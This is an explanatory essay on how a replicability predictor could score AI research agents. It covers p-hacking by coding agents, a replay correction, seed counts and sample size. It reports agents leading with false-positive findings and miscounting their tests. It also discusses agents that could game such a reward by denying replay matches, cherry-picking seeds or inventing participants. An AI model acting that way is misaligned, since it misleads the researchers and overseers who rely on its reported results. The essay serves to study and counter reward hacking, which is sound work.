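Selecting for significance inflates effect sizes even when nobody searches for a significant result. In a trial with 100 people in each of two groups and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the standard error is 0.14, so an estimate has to reach 0.28 to be significant. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore too large, and these estimates average 0.37, nearly twice the true effect. A typical one has a z-score of 2.6, which implies a 74% chance that a replication of the same size would succeed, but the actual chance is only 29%.

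If journals or reward models keep only significant results, they keep the overestimates. This is one likely reason effects in the SCORE replications were less than half as large as in the original studies. An agent that tries many analyses adds to the problem because it can pick the one in which chance error helped most. When the true effect is zero, the whole reported effect is error or bias.

Another reason effect size is a risky cue is that smaller studies need larger estimates to reach significance. With 25 people per group instead of 100, the estimate has to reach 0.55. An agent rewarded for large significant effects could get more reward by running many small studies than a few large ones.

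### What agents report when there is nothing to find

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents report significant results when every true effect is zero. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment support programme, with 2,000 participants at four sites. Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured 6 and 12 months after the programme. The agents had to estimate the programme's effect with a standard regression, but could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and which variables to control for.

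Each agent had to report one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The prompt did not require a significant result, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value of 0.05 or lower for 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88% and GPT-6-Luna for 98%. An agent that reported any significant result it found would need to run about 15 independent tests per dataset to reach Opus's rate and 76 to reach Luna's.

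The individual analyses were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on new datasets with no effects, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the 5% expected from a valid test. The false findings came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it.

Opus, Sonnet and Sol adjusted the p-values of nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300 by their own count. Luna did so for 58% of its significant findings. But no agent returned the adjusted p-value as its headline result, and only 7% to 25% of the significant reports, depending on the agent, gave it in their opening. A predictor that extracted only the headline number would miss the correction that a careful reader would find further down.

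The agents' corrections aren't dependable either. A correction such as Bonferroni's works if the researcher lists every candidate test before seeing the data. The agents instead counted the tests they ran, and that number depended on what they found along the way. When Sol analysed a well-known dataset on minimum wages, it counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194 tests. Penalizing agents for the number of tests they disclose would also give them a reason to disclose fewer.

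### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't depend on the agent's own count. It estimates how much more often the agent chooses an analysis when that analysis gives a low p-value.

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.02. If the same agent were given 1,000 datasets in which the effect is zero, the reported analysis would give a p-value of 0.02 or lower in 20 of them. Suppose the agent would choose that analysis for 10 of those 20 datasets, but for only 98 of the other 980. It would then report the analysis 108 times, and 10 of those reports, or 9.3%, would have a p-value of 0.02 or lower, so the corrected p-value is 0.093.

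The selection multiplier is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on favourable datasets, divided by the rate across all datasets. Here it is 50% divided by 10.8%, or about 4.6, so the corrected p-value is 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.09. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often whatever the result, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would need no correction.

Nobody has 1,000 fresh datasets, so the method uses random subsamples of the original one:

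1. The agent analyses the full data under a fixed prompt and hands over its program, which produces the reported p-value, p.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples, such as 200 of the 2,000 participants, and run the program on each. They separate the subsamples on which it gives a p-value of p or lower from the rest.
3. They reset the agent and run it again from the original prompt, once on each of a few hundred subsamples from both groups. The replayed agent knows nothing of the first analysis.
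4. After choosing its analysis, each replay describes its statistical model and hypothesis. It then sees the original description and judges whether the two match.
5. The researchers calculate the share of replays that chose the original analysis, a₁ among the favourable subsamples and a₀ among the others.

The corrected p-value is then

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

which is the calculation from the 1,000 datasets written as a formula.

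Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to the minimum-wage data that David Card and Alan Krueger collected from fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They asked Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. Luna reported that New Jersey's minimum-wage increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. In the replays, it chose the same analysis for 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. This gave a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. The upper bound, which allows for the limited number of replays, was 0.052, just too high to count as significant.

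The correction worked well in simulations. On the imaginary employment trial, Luna's own p-values were significant in 97 of 99 usable datasets. The corrected test, which used 640 replays per dataset, was significant in 5.1% of them. Gunsilius and colleagues also took data from three published economics studies and scrambled or invented the treatment so that it could have no effect. Luna reported significant results 97% of the time on this data, and the correction reduced this to 5.9%.

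The method needs several assumptions:

- The people or groups in the data must be independent of one another, which rules out most time series.
- Nobody may revise the prompt after seeing results.
- The agent's tendency to select favourable results must be similar in the subsamples and the full data.
- The agent must choose the original analysis often enough for the replays to measure how often. In 19 of the 99 datasets from the employment trial, no replay chose it at all, so the method gave no estimate.

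Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and judges the matches correctly, which they label "trust your agent". That is reasonable when a researcher has delegated some work, but much less so when the agent's reward depends on the answer. An agent could lower its multiplier by denying matches on favourable subsamples. Gunsilius and colleagues used a stronger model to check Luna's matches in the minimum-wage example, and a reward model would need at least a check like that.

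Replays also can't detect selection that happened in earlier training runs. An agent that has learned to favour one analysis of a dataset may choose it on every subsample, even when the result is unfavourable, so the multiplier would be close to 1 and the correction would do almost nothing. Gunsilius and colleagues did not train agents on their datasets, so they had no reason to test this. They did remove names, dates and other clues from the three economics studies because they worried that agents might remember published results.

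The other drawback is the time and money that replays take. Running a finished program takes seconds or less, but repeating the search that led to it can take far longer, in one case 157,000 times as long. The simulations used 240 or 640 replays per analysis, and the minimum-wage example used about 3,000. If each replay cost the $1.68 that Miao and colleagues paid for a run, 240 would cost about $400. A builder could afford that for a sample of papers, but hardly for every output in training.

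### Why studies of agents disagree

Other experiments have found less p-hacking than Gunsilius and colleagues did, or found it under different conditions. The results vary with the model, the prompt, the task and the definition of p-hacking.

Miao and colleagues studied whether an agent's stated beliefs affect its results. They gave agents opposing personas, such as a researcher who favours immigration and one who opposes it, and told both to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, using earlier results to choose the next ten, and then reported one of the 100. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents with opposing personas tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between their estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The agents' gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as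 they explored, and widened again when they chose which model to report. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any relationship.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question and found almost the opposite. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. Telling the agents that the researcher opposed immigration changed their methods, but not their average estimates or conclusions.

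Differences between model generations probably explain much of this. Miao and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gunsilius and colleagues got similar results when they repeated that experiment with the same model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the effect disappeared, and no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona. Yet the same GPT-6-Luna reported significant results in 97 of 99 datasets with no effects. Evidently, a model whose results don't follow its persona can still report false positives when asked for a compelling finding.

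Explicit pressure had a much larger effect in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues too. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, but it left out the rule it normally used to draw a conclusion from them, such as requiring most to be negative and significant. A scorer that checked only the reported numbers could miss this, because the error was in the conclusion drawn from them.

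Gunsilius and colleagues cite a Stanford working paper by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), as evidence that agents' analyses are sensitive to prompting. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, earlier work of this kind found that explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while suggesting a direction shifted the estimates only modestly. But if low p-values earn more reward during training, an agent can learn to search for them whatever the prompt says.

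The task also matters. Sonnet 5.5 reported false findings for 74% of the imaginary trials, but on the minimum-wage data its multiplier was almost exactly 1. It declined to lead with the most significant result, explaining that the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It also mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its replays. Recognizing the data could have made it more cautious, but the multiplier rose only to 1.01 when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the dataset. They conclude that selection depends on both the model and the context, so finding little selection on one task is weak evidence about the next.

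The most reassuring result comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days to work on each, and $3,000 for model use. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The team found no significant reward hacking in the agents' logs and code, although seven of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to p-hack or cherry-pick its results. The agents started with attractive claims but replaced them with negative results when the evidence didn't support them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

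Several features of the task could have kept the agents honest. Nobody asked them for a compelling finding from a fixed dataset. They could run new experiments, in which a lucky result would often fail to repeat, and they repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers that criticized weak evidence. With only five runs, two of them pilots, the study also can't rule out a problem that occurs in a minority of projects.

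Kirgis and colleagues also used a narrow definition, looking for agents that hid or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. Some of their collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, but it fell outside the definition. Much of what Gunsilius and colleagues measured would also fall outside it, since an agent can disclose all 300 of its tests and still lead with a false positive. One of the expert reviewers wrote that the results in the paper he read "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", a complaint that is compatible with finding no deception.

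*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) draws a related distinction between analysts who lack the skill to find the truth and those who have the skill but lack integrity. For a reward model, the agent's motives matter less than whether its choice of analysis depended on the result. In another experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, Luna tried six outcomes in a survey about welfare and described the search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then reported the outcome with the clearest estimate. In the replays, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the p-value was at least as low as the one it reported.

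Reading the paper more closely won't reveal this kind of selection. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the agents' analyses passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts reviewed 40 of them and passed 78% of those by majority vote. Two AI reviewers judged 99.5% of Luna's minimum-wage analyses sound. Each analysis was defensible, but the reviewers could not see what the agent would have done if the numbers had come out differently.

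### Which p-value to score

A reported p-value is a reasonable cue for human work that resembles the training data, because the predictor has already learned how often results with such p-values replicate. It is a poor reward for an agent that can choose among analyses, because it mostly rewards the agent for searching for an analysis that gives a low p-value. If a builder's logs confirm that the agent ran a single planned analysis, the formula at the start of this section applies again.

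Miao and colleagues suggest a different statistic, the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, they have agents with varied personas generate many analyses and compare the reported result with theirs. An extreme m-value can reveal an unusual choice of method. But the m-value depends on which personas the builder includes, and it doesn't test whether the effect exists. In data with no effect, a chance pattern may appear in most reasonable analyses, and then the m-value will look unremarkable.

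The replay correction does address chance patterns, but it costs money and reduces statistical power. Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect to their imaginary trial, a 6.2-point rise in employment. A planned test would detect this effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets. With a larger effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% for the planned test and 88% for the corrected one. The correction is best suited to auditing a finished paper when nobody can get more data, as with a historical dataset.

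A simpler option, suggested earlier for exploratory research, is to seal half of the data for the final test. As long as nothing about the sealed half has reached the agent, its p-value is valid however many analyses the agent tried on the other half, and the search does not inflate the estimated effect. Gunsilius and colleagues object that splitting the data restricts the agent's flexibility, and it does leave less data for both exploration and the final test.

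However, the loss of power may be no worse than with replays. A planned test that detects the 6.2-point effect 79% of the time in the full sample would detect it about 50% of the time in half the sample. With half the sample, it would detect the 9.6-point effect about 86% of the time. An agent that explored only half the data would sometimes pick the wrong outcome, so its actual rates would be somewhat lower. But these rates are close to the corrected test's rates with 240 replays, and they require one run of the agent instead of 241.

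The agent can avoid even that loss when new data are easy to produce, as in simulations and many machine-learning experiments. It can use its whole first dataset to choose the analysis, and the environment can generate a second one of the same size for the test. In the imaginary trials with the 6.2-point effect, the programs Luna had chosen gave significant results on 68% of new datasets, compared with 100% on the data it had searched. A predictor could use the p-value and effect size from the new dataset instead of those in the manuscript.

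## Sample size, random seeds and statistical power

A new dataset allows a fair test of a claim, but if the dataset is small, the test can miss a real effect or give a badly wrong estimate of its size. Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result if an effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually raise it by collecting more data. An agent that recruits more participants or repeats a training run more times improves its evidence. It can also increase the reported sample size in ways that add little or no evidence, and several of these are very easy when the experiments run on a computer.

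### How much data a study needs

Suppose a study compares a treated group with an untreated group of the same size, n. If we measure the effect in standard deviations, the standard error of the estimate is √(2/n), so four times as many people halve the error. For a two-sided test with a threshold of 0.05, the number of people per group that gives 80% power is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true effect, 1.96 is the z-score the result must reach, and 0.84 is the margin that lets 80% of estimates reach it. An effect of 0.4 requires about 98 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 requires about 392.

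Many published studies are much smaller. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, extracted 487,996 test results from 35,515 psychology papers published between 1975 and 2017. The median test used 48 people, and its power fell short of 80% unless the true effect was at least 0.8. A test comparing two groups of 24 would have only about a 28% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4.

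Low power also makes the significant results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At 20% power they detect 20 of the true effects, and they also get 45 false positives from the other 900 hypotheses, so 31% of their findings are true. At 90% power they detect 90 true effects and get the same 45 false positives, so 67% are true. In general,

share of significant findings that are true = θ × power / (θ × power + (1 − θ) × α)

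where θ is the share of tested hypotheses that are true and α is the significance threshold. The table uses θ = 10% and α = 0.05. For the replication rates, it assumes that each replication has 90% power. The last column uses Schneck's model of p-hacking, and assumes that researchers turn a fifth of their non-significant results into significant ones.

| Power of the original study | Findings that are true | Findings that would replicate | Findings that are true, with p-hacking |
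|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 29% | 14% |
| 50% | 53% | 49% | 22% |
| 80% | 64% | 59% | 28% |
| 90% | 67% | 61% | 30% |

Raising power from 20% to 90% therefore doubles the replication rate, which makes sample size one of the few cues with a clear causal path to replication. But a high-powered study with this much p-hacking is no more reliable than a study with 20% power and no p-hacking.

The result also depends heavily on θ. If half the hypotheses are true, 80% of findings are true even at 20% power. If only 1% are true, as might happen when an agent generates hypotheses by the thousand, 90% power still leaves 85% of findings false. When so few hypotheses are true, a stricter threshold helps more than higher power. With 98 people per group and a true effect of 0.4, a threshold of 0.005 reduces power to about 50%, but it raises the share of true findings from 64% to 92% when θ is 10%.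 Restoring 80% power would take about 166 people per group.

### Why weak claims pay more

Data cost the same whether the claim is strong or weak, but the money is much more likely to be well spent on a strong claim. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that designed and ran psychology experiments online. The 288 participants cost about $4,500, or roughly $16 each. At that price, a study with two groups of 98 people costs about $3,100.

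If there is a true effect of 0.4, four in five such studies reach significance, so an agent that kept running them would spend about $3,800 per significant result. If there is no effect, only one in 20 reaches significance, and the agent would spend about $61,000. With 24 people per group, the two figures are $2,700 and $15,000. The larger sample makes a false positive four times as expensive, and raises its cost relative to a true positive from about 6 times to 16 times.

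Economists call this kind of cue a costly signal. The agent doesn't need to know which of its claims are weak, because the results will show which ones are. However, small studies use fewer resources per significant result, even when the effect is real. An agent rewarded equally for every significant result would therefore run small studies, so a score must reward sample size itself to encourage large ones.

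Sample size works as a signal under four conditions:

- **The hypothesis and analysis are fixed in advance.** Otherwise the agent can collect one large sample and search it, which costs far less than collecting 20.
- **The observations are independent.** Measuring the same person again usually adds much less than measuring somebody new.
- **The agent reports every study it runs.** If it can hide 19 failures, the reader sees one large, successful study.
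- **Someone verifies the count.** An agent can type a larger number into a manuscript for nothing.

### Seeds as sample size

In machine learning, increasing the sample size often means doing more training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. The computer generates these choices from a number called a seed, so repeating a run with a different seed changes them.

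The formula for people also gives the number of seeds needed for each of two methods, where d is the true difference between the methods divided by the standard deviation across seeds. If that standard deviation is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 98.

According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson, Islam and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a benchmark in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. They changed only the seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.0016. That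 p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test covered the whole of each curve, and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. Still, the averages did differ, and a paper that used one group as its new method and the other as its baseline would have reported an improvement.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how the number of runs affects reported results on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. They trained five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs, but the median score, the benchmark's usual measure, needed 50 to 100 to become stable. They recommend averaging the middle half of the scores instead, which is stable with fewer runs.

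More recent studies show that no single number of seeds suits every experiment. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds were too few to rank the methods reliably. The average confidence interval narrowed from about 40% of the score at three seeds to 22% at five, and narrowed slowly after that. But in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained language models to write code, three seeds were enough because the larger model's scores varied by less than half a percentage point across them, and the differences of interest were much larger.

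A predictor that rewards the number of seeds would misjudge both cases, because that number matters only relative to the noise and the size of the claimed gain. The predictor's builder could instead reward a narrow confidence interval, as long as the interval accounts for the right sources of error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the training seed moved a language model's results by about twice the error bar that papers usually quote, which accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

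### Observations that share an error

Averaging many readings from one thermometer gives a precise account of what that thermometer reads, but it can't reveal that the thermometer runs hot. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, use this analogy for replications that share some hidden feature. If each pair of m observations has a correlation of ρ, the observations carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

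effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between observations is ρ = 0.1, 100 of them are equivalent to about 9 independent observations, and 274 to about 10. Adding more never raises the effective sample size above 1/ρ.

Suppose an agent assigns 100 people to two groups and asks each person 50 questions, and the answers from any one person have a correlation of 0.5. Each person's 50 answers then carry about as much information as 2 independent answers, so the full set of 5,000 is equivalent to about 196. An analysis that treats all 5,000 as independent makes the standard error five times too small. If the treatment does nothing, that analysis will still find a significant effect about 70% of the time. Checking the sample size would not catch the mistake, because the dataset does contain 5,000 answers.

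The remedy is to average results within each independent unit before calculating the error. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) does this for agents trained to act in simulated environments. It tests each agent in three episodes, averages the three results, and calculates the uncertainty from the ten seed averages instead of the 30 individual episodes.

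Separate papers can also share an error. Wehr and colleagues' agents wrote up three studies that used the same 288 people. If those people were unusual in some respect, all three papers could have the same error. A predictor that scored each paper separately would count the sample three times.

Seeds have the same weakness, because runs with different seeds still have a lot in common. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five machine-learning tasks. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as drawing a new sample of data. The search for good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, added about as much variance as the weights did. The paper also compared repeats that kept the same hyperparameters with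 fully independent runs, which each used new data and a new hyperparameter search. Changing only the initial weights was never equivalent to more than about two fully independent runs, even with 100 seeds. Changing everything except the hyperparameters was equivalent to as many as 100 on some tasks, and took no more computing than changing the weights alone.

Adding seeds also doesn't test whether a result holds on other benchmarks. Henderson and colleagues compared two algorithms, DDPG and TRPO, on simulated robots. On the cheetah, DDPG scored 5,037 on average and TRPO scored 1,254. On a hopping robot, DDPG scored 1,632 and TRPO scored 2,965. Running another thousand seeds on the cheetah would make DDPG's lead there more certain, but wouldn't show that TRPO scores higher on the hopping robot.

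Small test sets also make scores less reliable. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained language models that answer questions by searching, using five seeds for each. Scores varied across seeds by up to one percentage point on test sets with thousands of questions, and by more than two points on a set of 125. More seeds would average out that variation, but not the error from having sampled only 125 questions. For a system that answers half of such questions correctly, this sampling error alone gives a standard error of about 4.5 points. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training language models on a small budget, describes a ranking from 36 test examples that changed when the test grew to 500.

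Simulated participants may be the most tempting shortcut of this kind for an agent. Instead of paying people, it could ask a language model to answer as 10,000 different people. The answers would vary, but they would all come from one model, so collecting more would not average out that model's biases. Suppose the model's answers to two versions of a question differ by 0.1 standard deviations because of a habit people don't share. With 10,000 simulated participants per group, the z-score would be about 7. The result might replicate perfectly with the same model but disappear with people. Simulated participants are a legitimate sample for a claim about the model, but a predictor should count them as zero people for a claim about people.

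### Choosing which seeds to report

Averaging scores over ten random seeds reduces the random error to about a third of a standard deviation. Reporting only the best of the ten scores adds about 1.5 standard deviations to the expected result. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a method no better than the baseline will, on average, appear to beat the baseline's mean score by nearly 8 points.

An agent can hide cherry-picking by reporting several seeds. If it runs 100 and reports the best ten, their average will be about 1.7 standard deviations too high. Their spread will be less than half the true spread, so the result will look precise as well as large. A predictor that counts seeds would give full credit for ten.

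Human researchers have done milder versions of this. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included code that searched for the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can also select seeds without realizing that they are making multiple comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues describe a case where selecting high scores reversed a conclusion. CURL appeared to beat an older method, DER, but CURL's reported scores were computed from maximum scores instead of final ones. DER came out far ahead when it was scored the same way.

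Research agents constantly select among noisy scores, because they usually build on whichever program has scored best so far. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents share one current best program. They accept a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately and rerun smaller gains once with a new seed. The rerun matters because a lucky program, once accepted, distorts every later comparison, but a single rerun is a weak check. If the current best program's score comes from a single typical run, an equally good rival will beat it twice in a row one time in three, because each of the three runs is equally likely to be the worst.

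Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, use a stricter procedure. Their agent tunes programs that learn to steer spacecraft, and it may search optimistically. After the search, a separate audit measures the noise between seeds, reruns the best configuration on new seeds, and removes the agent's edits one at a time to see which mattered. In both test problems, the improvement exceeded the noise by many standard deviations.

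For a reward, the environment can also draw the seeds itself after the agent submits its final program, and count the result from every seed. The agent then can't choose which seeds to report. I infer this from how selection works; these studies did not test it. The environment would have to stop the program from ignoring or overriding the seeds.

New seeds test only the program that the agent submitted, but papers usually make claims about a method, and a replication team may write its own code. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several programs for each of several machine-learning ideas, then picked the best-scoring program for the idea that looked strongest. On data not used in the choice, the chosen programs beat the baseline by 0.48 percentage points when the agents worked under tight limits and by 0.80 when they had more freedom. New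 programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 points under tight limits and 0.35 with more freedom.

More than half of the gain therefore came from the particular program rather than the idea. A few tasks account for most of this difference, which was only about 0.03 points on the median task. The main experiment also used a single family of models. But extra seeds would rarely have exposed the problem, because 69% to 83% of the programs, depending on the experiment, scored exactly the same with all three seeds. An agent could report many identical runs of such a program without adding any evidence.

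### Stopping when the result is significant

An agent can also inflate its evidence by choosing when to stop collecting data based on the results. Suppose it tests the accumulated data after each equal-sized batch of participants and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If there is no effect, five tests raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 14%. Ten raise it to 19%, and 100 to about 37%. With no limit on the number of tests, the agent is certain to get a false positive eventually.

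The finished paper might contain no false statement, since the participants exist, the count is right and the final test is the standard one. A large sample may look impressive, but an agent that stops at its first significant result gets a large sample only after many nonsignificant ones. Choosing the sample size in advance avoids the problem, as does using a stricter threshold at every test, which for ten tests would be about 0.011.

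In *CRAX*, three runs with different seeds happened to agree closely on two of the eight tasks, which gave narrow confidence intervals that the next 17 runs contradicted. An agent that added seeds only while its interval was wide would have stopped early on those two tasks.

### Very large samples

With enough data, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations in a dataset with 100,000 records per group has a z-score of about 4.5 and a p-value below 0.00001. The formula for the chance of replication gives 99%, but only if the replication has the same sample size. With 98 people per group, the chance is about 3%, barely more than if the effect did not exist. An agent that gained reward by analysing ever larger datasets could fill its papers with effects that are real but useless, and too small for an ordinary laboratory to confirm reliably.

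One answer is to require an effect to be large as well as significant. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest accepting a new method only if its improvement is statistically significant and it outperforms the existing one in at least about 75% of paired runs. If the scores are normally distributed, that means a gap of nearly one standard deviation. This rule screens out trivial gains, but a biased gain can be large enough to pass. Collecting more of the same data doesn't reduce bias, as in the earlier example of scraped records, so detecting it requires data from a different source, such as another benchmark or another group of people.

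### What an extra unit of evidence costs an agent

| Extra unit | Approximate cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One online participant, in Wehr and colleagues' experiment | $16 | One more independent person |
| One run with the same hyperparameters, in Bouthillier and colleagues' comparison | 13 minutes of computing | A run that shares some of its luck with the others |
| One run with a new hyperparameter search, in the same comparison | 11 hours of computing | A fully independent run |

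Each new human participant is normally an independent unit and costs about as much as the last. In computing, the repeat runs that use the fewest resources share sources of random variation, and a fully independent run in this comparison took 51 times the resources. An agent rewarded for the number of runs would choose the less independent kind. Ning and colleagues calculate that, in their own experiments, an agent judging an idea should write another program and run it once rather than run a second seed, unless writing a program takes at least 9.5 to 13 times the resources of running a seed.

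Computational studies are also much cheaper to repeat until one succeeds. Wehr and colleagues spent about $114 per project on running the agents, so payments to participants made up most of the cost. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that spent $9.86 and less than two hours on a project in mathematics and computer science, from choosing a problem to writing the report. It found nothing new and said so in the report. At that price, 20 attempts would cost about $200, compared with $61,000 for 20 studies with 98 people per group. Unreported failures are therefore a much larger worry in computational work, and the evidence that sample size deters weak claims applies mainly to studies that collect data from people.

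As compute gets cheaper, the number of seeds becomes an even weaker signal of careful work. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games used to take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. Using many seeds then showed that a paper's authors had money and had taken trouble, so a predictor trained on such papers might learn to give weight to the seed count. When an agent can add seeds for a few cents, the count no longer separates careful work from careless work. The extra runs still reduce the error of the mean, so they should still count as evidence.

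The cost of human data doesn't deter an agent that invents its participants. But the survey platform's payment records are outside the agent's control, so a builder can compare the number of people the platform paid with the number in the dataset. This comparison won't reveal whether one person answered from several accounts or had a language model fill in the questionnaire.

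## Author, venue, field and type of claim

A replicability predictor can also use a paper's author, venue, field and type of claim. An agent in training usually can't change the author, and its drafts have no journal yet, so author and venue mostly distort its scores without teaching it anything. However, an agent that chooses its own questions can change the field and type of claim.

### Why background predicts replication

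Experienced researchers may run better studies because they have learned which measurements are unreliable and which procedures go wrong. But scientists whose findings hold up probably also attract more citations and more money for large studies, so causation could run the other way. If good work earns citations, an agent that gets citations some other way will not become more reliable.

Journals may matter because editors can demand larger samples or shared data. But journals also specialize, so it is hard to separate their standards from the habits of a field. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), the best-known replication project in psychology, shows the problem. The encyclopedia article *Replication crisis* lists the project's replication rates as 23% for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and 48% for the *Journal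 of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition*. The rates for the two subfields were 25% in social psychology and 50% in cognitive psychology. The gap between the journals is as large as the gap between the subfields, so editorial standards may explain little of the difference between the journals.

A journal's prestige is a poor guide too. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) compared citation counts and impact factors with the accuracy of statistical reporting, the strength of the evidence and the results of 190 replication attempts. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent papers receive. The relationships were weak and inconsistent, and some were negative. Dougherty and Horne used impact factors from 2017 even for much older papers, which could have hidden a modest relationship.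 However, they also cite two earlier studies, in social psychology and cognitive neuroscience, which found that journals with higher impact factors tended to publish studies with less statistical power (a correlation of about −0.42).

Fields differ in replicability partly because their effects differ in size. In the data that Altmejd and colleagues used, the original effects averaged a correlation of 0.33 in social psychology and 0.47 in cognitive psychology, and the social psychology p-values were slightly higher. Social psychology studies also tested interactions more often (44% compared with 27%). The random forest was about as accurate without discipline labels, partly because it still had the effect sizes, p-values and claim types that make one field's findings more replicable than another's. Deleting the label therefore doesn't remove the field's influence from a score.

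The differences are less clear outside psychology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that SCORE's replication rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across disciplines, but some of those estimates were very uncertain.

### Authors, universities and media coverage

Wu and colleagues compared the scores that their text model gave to 14,126 psychology papers. Scores were higher for papers whose authors had more publications and citations, and lower for papers that had received more media attention. Neither the prestige of an author's university nor the paper's own citation count was related to its score. Experiments had a mean score of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for other studies, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Among subfields, personality psychology scored 0.55 and developmental psychology 0.36.

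These are correlations with a model's scores, and nobody has tried to replicate most of the papers. The model's only input was text, so an author's record could correlate with the score only through the writing. Experienced authors may run stronger studies and describe them accordingly, or they may just have learned to write in a style the model scores highly. The correlation would look the same either way. It may also be weak, because in a sample of 14,126 papers even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant.

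The team checked some of the results against actual replications. Yang Yang, one of the researchers, told the University of Notre Dame that replication success was positively related to the first author's cumulative citations. How often other papers cited a study was unrelated to whether it had replicated. Other evidence about experience is mixed. Altmejd and colleagues found that features beyond the effect size and p-value, including the number of authors, improved their predictions. The Open Science Collaboration's earlier analysis had suggested that the researchers' experience was unimportant. Kellogg Insight reports that the first author's seniority made no difference, which could be consistent with the finding about cumulative citations if those citations reflect something other than years in the profession.

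Yang attributes the media coverage result to journalists' preference for surprising findings, which replicate less often. The pattern may not extend beyond psychology. In cancer biology, *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses* reports that fully replicated studies had higher Altmetric scores, a measure of online attention, than studies that replicated partly or not at all. A predictor can't use media coverage to score an unpublished paper, but the text may show that a claim is surprising. An agent could respond by choosing less surprising claims.

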